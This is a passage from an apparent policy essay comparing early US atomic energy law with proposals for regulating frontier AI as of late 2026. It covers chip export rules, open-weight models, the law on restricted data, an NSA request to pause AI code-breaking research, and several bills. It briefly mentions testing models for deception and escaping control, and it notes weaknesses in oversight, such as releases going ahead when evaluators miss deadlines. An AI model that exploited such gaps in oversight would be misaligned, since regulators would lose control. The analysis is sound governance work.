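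The comparison also leaves out part of what regulation cost. Both plants represent projects finished under the rules of the 1980s, so a requirement that made every reactor more expensive barely affects the difference in their costs. Forsyth and colleagues call their scenario a stylised exercise, and their paper is mainly about how to write construction contracts. Their 22.2 per cent is not an estimate of the regulator's share of the historical rise in costs.

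### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. Regulation was responsible for some of the overrun. Before the builders had poured any nuclear-grade concrete, they were in an $800 million dispute with the owners over late regulatory approvals. The disputed amount was about 4% of the $21 billion overrun.

Pielke takes the main causes from a 2024 Energy Department report. Some components failed their tests 40 to 80 per cent of the time, and workers had to redo them. Prefabricated sections arrived late and incomplete, the engineers had not done enough design work before construction started, and few of the workers had built a reactor before. Workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, both at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned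 in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The second Vogtle reactor went better and cost less than the first.

Critics of the NRC can reply that the workers were inexperienced because nobody had built reactors for thirty years, and that regulation helped cause that gap. That is fair, but it brings back the question of why utilities stopped ordering reactors.

### How much to blame on regulation

The evidence does not support a single figure for the share of the collapse that regulation caused. Refusals by the NRC explain essentially none of it, and the 1946 monopoly explains little if any. According to the utilities, regulation contributed to at least 37 of the 100 cancellations, always alongside other causes. Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the rise in costs, especially for plants that were half built in 1979, but no study shows that it caused most of it.

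Better data might narrow the range, but the effects of regulatory delay and interest rates can't be fully separated because each increases the other. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over six years and borrows at 4 per cent. With interest, the plant has cost about $1.13 billion by the time it opens. If new rules stretch the work to twelve years, the total is $1.28 billion. If the work stays on schedule but the interest rate is 12 per cent, it is $1.46 billion. With both the delay and the higher rate, it is $2.24 billion. The delay alone adds about $150 million and the higher rate alone adds about $330 million, but together they add $1.1 billion. More than half of that increase comes from the combination, and any division of this part between regulation and interest rates is arbitrary.

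It is also unclear what utilities would have done if the rules had been more stable and cheaper to follow. They had far too much capacity by 1975, so they would surely have cancelled many of the same reactors. They might have started ordering again in the 1990s, once much of the surplus was gone, but by then they could buy power from independent producers or build gas plants.

A rule can be expensive without being excessive. Koomey and Hultman accept that the NRC may have gone too far in some cases after Three Mile Island, but they think the accident justified some tightening. A fair account would compare each rule's cost with the accidents it prevented, and none of these studies attempts that.

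### Early authority and strict rules

Even if regulation had caused the whole collapse, that would not show Congress regulated too early. The AEC could license reactors from 1954, and utilities ordered them in large numbers in the 1960s under the same law. The rules became much stricter in the 1970s, after reactors grew larger, a court enforced a general environmental law and, in 1979, an accident frightened the public. A government that had waited until 1970 to regulate would have faced the same pressures. Congress waited decades to seriously limit smoke from coal-fired power plants, and utilities still had to buy expensive equipment. France set up a state atomic agency in 1945 and went on to build one of the world's largest reactor fleets.

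The early law did matter in one respect, because it let utilities get a construction permit without a final design. They started many plants with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, then had to alter buildings already under construction when the rules changed. A stricter AEC that insisted on finished designs would have delayed more applicants in the 1960s but might have saved them a great deal of money later. Vogtle had a combined licence, which was meant to settle design questions before construction, but its builders still started work before finishing enough of the engineering.

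## Which advantages of 1946 a government would have over AI

When the AEC opened in January 1947, the government already owned the bomb material, the plants that made it and the main wartime patents. It paid for the experts' work, it was practically the only customer, and there were few private investors to compensate. The public had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In late 2026 the American government has few of these advantages with AI. It can control some of the chips, and it has more informal influence over the leading companies than its legal powers suggest.

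### Private plants and private money

Private companies own most of the advanced chips in the United States and the data centres that hold them. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Not quite all of that goes on AI, but it is roughly twenty times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion, or $35 billion to $40 billion in today's money.

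Congress did not have to buy the atomic plants in 1946, but today it would have to pay the owners of AI data centres. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this year's infrastructure spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion, so buying only what they added in 2026 could cost about that much. Congress could avoid most of this expense by licensing data centres instead, as it did with reactors in 1954, although no utility at that time already had a reactor that it could lose.

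The investors are also a much larger group than the atomic contractors were. In late October, worries about AI spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, by $1 trillion. Many Americans hold shares in these companies through their pensions. A regulator that threatened the companies' returns would face opposition from people who have never thought about AI policy.

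### A small customer

The AEC could set its contractors' terms because it was almost the only customer for atomic work. AI companies have many customers besides the government. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

Federal agencies use commercial models. In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic earned the full amount in one year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue at the August rate. Government purchases have probably grown since then, but they would have to reach $6.5 billion a year to make up a tenth of that revenue. A customer of this size can set conditions for its own contracts but has much less say over what the company sells to everyone else, because the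 company can turn the contract down.

### Experts and disasters

Under the contractor system, most atomic experts worked on government projects, whereas AI researchers mostly work on their employers' own products. A federal agency that wants to hire them has to compete with the salaries that companies pay.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, is a partial exception. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. The AEC could consult its own laboratories on reactor safety, even if it did not always listen to them. An AI authority outside the NSA would have to build most of its expertise in AI or borrow it from the companies.

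Congress already knew in 1946 that atomic weapons were dangerous. AI has not caused a disaster on the scale of the atomic bombings, and officials sometimes end up calming the public. Bitcoin fell sharply during a week of warnings about encryption in early December 2026. Afterwards, a US official quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) assured the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that there was no need to hoard food.

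Hiroshima was of limited use to lawmakers, though. It made them want custody of the material and the secrets, but they learned nothing from it about how a power station might fail. After an AI disaster, lawmakers could similarly pass a strict law about one danger and neglect the others. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb made proposals that would normally look naive or extreme seem worth considering. Most of these proposals, including the Baruch Plan, failed.

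### How long a lead lasts

Congress could keep atomic knowledge secret because the government held most of it. AI companies guard their best methods as trade secrets, but researchers have published a great deal, and some companies release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open-weight models have now. On 3 December the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives an average gap of about four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind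 on cyber*). All these figures compare released models, so they leave out any stronger ones still inside the laboratories.

Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union took about four years after the first American test to test its own bomb. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from the Soviet spying that AI companies could not keep their key ideas secret even with security as tight as that of wartime Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research just before the most powerful systems arrived.

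Suppose an AI authority held back a new American model for a year of safety tests. At the current pace, people could download a model of similar capability after about three to seven months. The review might still be worthwhile, because fewer people would have the dangerous capability in the meantime and potential victims could prepare. But the AEC could keep every private power reactor off the American market until it chose to license one, and an AI authority could not do the same with a capability that foreign companies give away.

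According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from releasing their models and perhaps from using Chinese ones, but it could not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing theirs.

### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are AI's nearest counterpart to fissionable material. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, only a few firms can make them, and an inspector can count them. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would therefore control AI through its chips, much as governments control the bomb through plutonium and enriched uranium.

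The United States already does this at its borders. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has increasingly restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres. Uranium never raised this problem, because nobody can use it remotely. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict remote access to chips (BIS, 2026).

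The rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, is rated at nearly 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

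Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by dividing its chips among several buildings. The rule also applies after a sale, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers may need a licence if it later wants to rent them to a Chinese company. Those already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them, though some American companies are exempt.

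Officials can therefore define a controlled quantity of computing power, count it and track it from one use to another. But the rule covers only exports, so an American company can buy any number of chips for a data centre in Texas without asking the department. The 1946 Act, by contrast, also controlled fissionable material inside the United States.

A domestic chip licence would also give the authority less control over models already in use than over future ones. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a company that lost its supply from the AEC eventually had to shut its reactor down. AI companies already own huge numbers of chips, which run for years without anything more from the manufacturer. A licence for new purchases would still matter, since companies that want to lead keep buying the latest chips.

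Physics also limits how far a designer can reduce the plutonium in a bomb, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 12,000 H100s today and the number halves every year. In four years it would take 750, just under the threshold in the export rule. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but it would soon be licensing universities and ordinary businesses.

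Chips also matter much less once training is over, so a rule about large clusters can limit who trains new models but does little to control copies of existing ones. A finished model is a file, and a copy of even a very large one can run on a few servers. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August, Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

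The November rule removed the special export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Little changed in practice, because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing that category. But American export law now has detailed controls on chips and no separate category for the models companies make with them, whereas Congress in 1946 controlled both reactors and the plutonium they produced.

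### Bomb secrets in a model

The law on restricted data is one part of the 1946 system that Congress has kept, and Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains why it may already apply to AI. Because restricted data are secret whoever produces them, a person who works out a bomb design from public sources can break the law by passing it on, even if they only have reason to believe that somebody will use it to injure the United States. The Attorney General can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

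In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the article. Language models combine public information all the time. Zhang and Henderson think a court would probably treat a model's instructions for building a bomb as restricted data, even if the model had learned everything from public documents.

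A company that runs a closed model can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so the weights themselves might count as restricted data from the moment training put restricted information into them, and publishing them could be illegal.

A prosecutor would also have to address intent. The judge in the 1979 case more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article could be harmful. By that logic, a company's own warnings could count against it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that its models were substantially closer to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks. If Zhang and Henderson are right, companies have a legal reason not to look for bomb knowledge in their models, or at least not to publish what they find, although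 a safety regulator would want them to do both.

The argument is plausible, but the precedent is weak. The judge's order was preliminary and does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later in 1979 after a newspaper printed similar information. A court can stop a magazine before it goes to press, but it cannot recover model weights that have been copied to thousands of computers. Zhang and Henderson accept that a release is permanent, and they ask for clear federal thresholds and a way for small developers to have their models checked. They also wonder whether secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can use models to rediscover the secrets. In that case, the government might do more good by guarding plutonium.

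They add that states may have no power to regulate nuclear information, because federal law already covers it. But the Atomic Energy Act does not make other dangerous discoveries secret. If a model designs a virus or finds a flaw in an encryption method, the result is not restricted data.

### The request to stop code-breaking

In December 2026 journalists revealed that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. American intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

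Unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, say that Anthropic has held back such research since October, that Google practically stopped in November, and that OpenAI also paused. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and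 were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The companies did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Citing this is odd if they had already stopped at the government's request. They may have disagreed with the pause and accepted it anyway, or stopped only part of the work.

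Congress made atomic information secret by statute. In this case the companies seem to have agreed to secrecy because officials asked. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is also considering stricter rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and might give the NSA the first look at important findings. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

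The NSA both protects codes and breaks them, a conflict of interest that critics of the AEC would recognise. If the agency sees a weakness first, it may be tempted to use it before anyone fixes it. On this occasion it publicly urged organisations to replace the affected encryption quickly, which counts in its favour, but Congress might still hesitate to give it permanent authority over such discoveries.

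The episode is evidence that the government can restrain AI companies without owning anything, but not that it could restrain their main business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how this work proceeds, but called encryption "a little bit of special case". A company loses little revenue by putting code-breaking research aside, far less than it would by withdrawing its best-selling model.

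Officials also seem to influence releases. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". Without published standards or decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are too strict, too lenient or inconsistent. In the 1950s the AEC also met applicants in private, but it had a statute and written rules, and it issued permits that opponents could challenge.

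### A developer in December 2026

Suppose an American company wants to train and sell a model better than any now available. The table compares its position with that of the company that wanted a reactor in 1947.

| What the company needs | The reactor company, 1947 | The AI developer, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | No useful quantity of fuel for a power station | Buys or rents chips, with no federal licence for use at home |
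| A plant | Only the AEC could own a large reactor | Owns or rents a data centre, subject to ordinary building and electricity rules |
| Technical knowledge | Closed to outsiders without clearance | Published research, its own secrets and anyone it can hire |
| Permission to operate | No licence until after a report to Congress | No federal licence to train a model |
| Permission to sell | Could resell only the AEC's spare energy | No federal licence, but officials may test the model and object |

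The developer gets past every point where the law stopped the reactor company. It may still face problems during training, for example if tests show that the model can find serious flaws in encryption. The developer would probably tell the government, and the NSA might ask it to stop that research and restrict the results. If the developer agreed, it could keep developing the model for other uses.

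If the AI company refused, nobody outside the government knows what would happen. Officials could threaten its federal contracts or make it harder for the company to export chips. If the model revealed restricted data, they could go to court on that ground, but they couldn't do so if it revealed only a flaw in encryption. The managers of the reactor company, by contrast, would have risked prison just for owning the plant.

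The release might also be hard to stop. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If our developer is not one of the six, it has not made even those commitments.

### Old problems for a new agency

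An AI authority would probably share several of the AEC's difficulties without its advantages. It would be short of experts from the start. The AEC's overworked reviewers had a year or more for each reactor, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

It would also face a foreign rival, as the AEC did. BIS now describes the United States as the "global leader" in advanced computing and says it wants the world to adopt American technology. During the encryption scare, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the administration's task force on superintelligence, similarly called cooperation with the companies essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (quoted by Caputo and colleagues). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the September accord as telling the companies to press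 ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

This is pressure to promote AI, but it differs from the pressure on the AEC, which had to persuade utilities to build reactors. AI companies are already building as fast as they can, so an AI authority would have less reason to soften its rules to attract companies. Opponents of a strict rule would more likely argue that it would help China or cause stock prices to fall.

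The regulator would also depend on the companies for information. AEC officials relied on applicants' hazard reports, but could compare them with results from government laboratories. The encryption warnings began with discoveries that the companies made in their unreleased models and chose to report. The NSA could judge the mathematics, but only after it learned of the discoveries. A law could require such reports, and inspectors inside the companies could look for unreported discoveries.

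### When early becomes too late

Congress can no longer act on today's chatbots and coding assistants before they go on sale. Supporters of an AI authority can argue that it may still act before the companies become indispensable. That is a reasonable way to think about timing, though a government can sometimes control firms it depends on. The AEC depended on General Electric and Union Carbide but could still give them orders, because it owned the plants and paid the bills.

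An AI authority would need some other way to make a threat of refusal believable. It might require licences for large training runs, or refuse access to new chips. It would also need to be able to carry out the threat without doing more damage than the model would. For example, the government might consider suspending a popular model for a month while experts investigate a dangerous fault. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces could switch to another supplier, it could issue the order without causing too much harm. If they could not, officials would probably look for reasons to leave the model running.

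The clearest sign that the time had passed would be officials leaving a model on sale because they could not manage without it, even though the government's own experts had found it too dangerous to sell. It would also be a bad sign if ministers or their advisers dropped a safety rule mainly to protect share prices, or if a regulator could no longer test a model without the company's staff. The authority would then have lost the advantage people hoped to gain by acting early, although Congress could still pass a stricter law after a disaster.

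Open-weight models complicate this test. If customers can switch to one within days, no single company is indispensable, and the government can suspend a company's model with tolerable disruption. But the suspension also achieves less, because anyone who wanted the suspended model for something dangerous may be able to use the open one instead.

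## AI bills and proposals that borrow from atomic law

Americans who want new AI laws often mention nuclear power but have copied little from the atomic statutes. None of the main proposals would give the government ownership of chips or models, whereas Congress gave it ownership of fissionable material in 1946. Their sponsors borrow more from later practice, including the NRC's structure, its inspectors stationed at power plants, and the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear sites. A House bill borrows most clearly from the 1946 Act, using its category of restricted data to define one kind of AI accident.

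Current federal policy is mostly voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to submit unreleased models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. The federation grew out of the scientists' lobby that fought the Army's atomic bill in 1945.

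### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act in July 2026 to address nuclear dangers that AI might cause. The Energy Department's national laboratories would test the most advanced models for problems such as giving out sensitive nuclear information or behaving deceptively (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to give the laboratories access.

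Deseret News' *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model generating restricted data or helping someone obtain a nuclear weapon unlawfully. Government scientists with security clearances could test a model for restricted data more safely than a company's own staff could. But if they found any, the company would have official notice that its model can produce it, which could make a later release of the weights harder to defend in court.

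AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists one Democratic co-sponsor for the bill and no action since it was introduced on 27 July. When Deseret News asked whether the bill might slow innovation, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said that testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later.

About four months later, Maloy and Jacobs returned to the subject of guardrails when they and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before an advanced model is released.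 Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

None of the three is close to becoming law. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce whatever it has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any AI regulation the Democrats pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with the Democrats.

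### Plans without a bill

Sunstein outlined the AI Regulatory Commission in sixteen short notes on 11 September, calling them "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". The five-member commission would make rules, demand reports from companies and fine them, and it could issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein has not decided whether it should license models, whereas Khanna would make it a crime to release one without a certificate.

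*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document from November with no named author, borrows from atomic practice more openly than any of the others. Under it, federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also need independent testing before use.

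*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers an "early outline" of legislation that would apply to Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block both training and release. Amodei also wants resident evaluators, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and some control over the whole industry's pace. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on its successors.

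The main alternative is an industry-funded regulator. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would submit models for tests up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy.

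| Choice | ATOMIC Act | Sunstein's commission | November framework | Amodei's outline | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Energy Department | New five-member commission | Several existing agencies | Left open | Private body under federal supervision |
| Power over models | Tests only | Rules, fines, emergency orders, perhaps licences | Required safeguards and resident examiners | Tests, with power to block training or release | Tests before release, voluntary at first |
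| Who employs the testers | National laboratories | Left open | Federal government | Government or organisations it licenses | The industry-funded body |
| Secrecy | Protects trade secrets | First report might have secret and public versions | Public hazard scale | Sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators | Unsettled |
| Required report | To Congress within a year, then annually | On risks, within 90 days | Hazard scale and plan within six months | Companies' own risk assessments | Left open |

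### Regulators inside departments that promote

All three of the stronger bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which has had a statutory duty to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce for more than a century. Under the SAFE AI Act, the official who decides whether to block a model would also be responsible for helping American companies sell their models abroad. The AEC's commissioners had much the same conflict, although none of these plans appears to include an outright promotional duty like the AEC's.

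The Energy Department is an awkward choice for a similar reason. It inherited the AEC's development work, including weapons, and in November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. This matters less under the ATOMIC Act, because the laboratories would test models for a narrow set of dangers and could not approve or refuse them.

The case for using an existing department is that it already employs people who can do the work. The Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. A separate agency might struggle to recruit. People raised the same objection to splitting the AEC, and it has more force now that companies pay AI researchers so much. However, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, and most of its other provisions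 would not take effect for 18 months. Congress could use some of that time to move CAISI out of the department.

Sunstein's commission would be separate from both departments. It would generally weigh costs and benefits when making rules, which the NRC is not allowed to do when deciding what protection is adequate. This requirement partly answers critics who say a safety regulator ignores what the public loses when it refuses permission. It would also give companies a respectable way to argue that a safety rule costs too much.

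A separate agency would still face pressure to keep up with China. Amodei proposes to address this by pairing domestic limits with stricter export controls, a block on remote access from China to data centres, and better protection for model weights. These measures might slow Chinese companies, but officials in Washington could still cite China to oppose rules they found inconvenient.

### Licences, vetoes and resident examiners

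Of the three bills, MONITOR comes closest to the 1954 reactor licence, because a release would be illegal until the government approved it. Amodei's outline resembles the AEC's two approvals in that the government could intervene before training and again before release. But Amodei asks for a power to block, which is weaker than a licence if a company may go ahead unless the government acts.

The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, as the AEC was in the late 1960s. Suppose a testing team needs 25 days for each model, can test only one at a time, and receives two on the same day. If companies need a licence before release, the second company waits 50 days. If they may release after 30 days unless the government objects, the second model can be released after only five days of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*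 (2026) describes this weakness in a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation but lets developers release a model if CAISI misses the deadline.

The November framework relies on examiners stationed inside the company, who would depend less on the company's own reports than the AEC's reviewers did. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it limits how long they can stay at one plant to keep them from getting too close to its staff. But the Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid. The framework does not explain who could stop a release if an examiner found the safeguards inadequate. Its only reply to people who doubt that the government can do the job is that they "seem to have lost faith that we can do hard things".

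### Who pays the testers

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members may acquire interests of their own. The three still think an industry-funded evaluator could work. They would fund the work of defining "safe" only with money from outside the industry, and let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

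Other groups want the government to do more. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026).

The bills also differ on who should do the evaluating. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent private organisations. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed in June that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system prevent them from choosing the most lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five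 frontier laboratories to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

The emergency cooling hearing gives some support for using government testers. Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified frankly there, and a contractor hoping for more business from a reactor maker might not have been as frank. But government AI testers would need funds that the department could not divert to its other programmes, as the AEC did with money for safety research. The White House is meanwhile moving towards private audits. Its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

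### Secret rules and secret findings

An AI regulator would have better reasons to keep some information secret than the AEC had for hiding its safety reviews, because testing a model may reveal a working cyberattack. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every company's best models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

A regulator can publish its rules more easily than its findings. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it publicly. Under the November framework, agencies would have to publish their hazard levels, so outsiders could at least argue about the standard. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Neither plan would necessarily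 let outsiders check a particular decision. An AI law could require the regulator to publish edited versions of test reports, much as Congress opened the Advisory Committee's reports in 1957.

### Removing commissioners

In 1946 Congress protected the AEC's commissioners from dismissal at will in the same words it had used for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. The Supreme Court had upheld the FTC's protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, so Congress had good reason to think the AEC's was constitutional. It used the same words again for the NRC in 1974.

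On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision 6–3. Trump had dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. She was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling affects roughly two dozen commissions and boards (Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*, 2026).

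Sunstein thinks Congress therefore probably lacks the power to create an independent AI commission, though the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and may allow others. The President might instead publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause, though Sunstein accepts that nobody could enforce the promise. It would also be least reliable when it mattered most, for example if the commissioners wanted to block a model that the President wanted American companies to sell.

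A commission could still be useful without this protection. Five people may notice more than one person would, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent. But a President could dismiss the dissenters and leave their seats empty. The ruling therefore removes one of the main advantages of a commission over a single head, such as the Commerce Secretary, whom the President could always dismiss. An industry-run body would have the same problem, because although the President could not dismiss its directors directly, he or she could probably dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervised them.

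Congress has lost less than it may seem. AEC commissioners were legally protected from dismissal throughout the years when critics accused them of favouring the industry, but that protection did nothing to resolve their conflicting duties. Judges, public hearings and the AEC's own scientists did more to expose the agency's mistakes. Congress can still require a regulator to publish its reasons, hear opponents and defend its decisions in court. Sunstein's notes include court review of the commission's rules and fines.

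### Reports to Congress

Section 7(b) of the 1946 Act let the AEC decide when to report to Congress on a new civilian use, and the AEC apparently never made such a report. The ATOMIC Act avoids this by setting deadlines. The Energy Department would report within a year on the risks it had found and on whether Congress should pass more laws, then update the report annually for the rest of the programme's seven years. Sunstein suggests a report within 90 days of the commission's creation.

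But neither report would delay anything, whereas licensing had to wait for the report that section 7(b) required. AI companies could release several models before the first ATOMIC report arrived, and releases would not be affected if Congress ignored it.

The reports would also cover much less than the study of effects on society that Congress ordered in 1946. The ATOMIC Act is limited to nuclear risks, and the tests that Amodei and Hassabis propose focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive people or escape control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the public will not trust a body that examines what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
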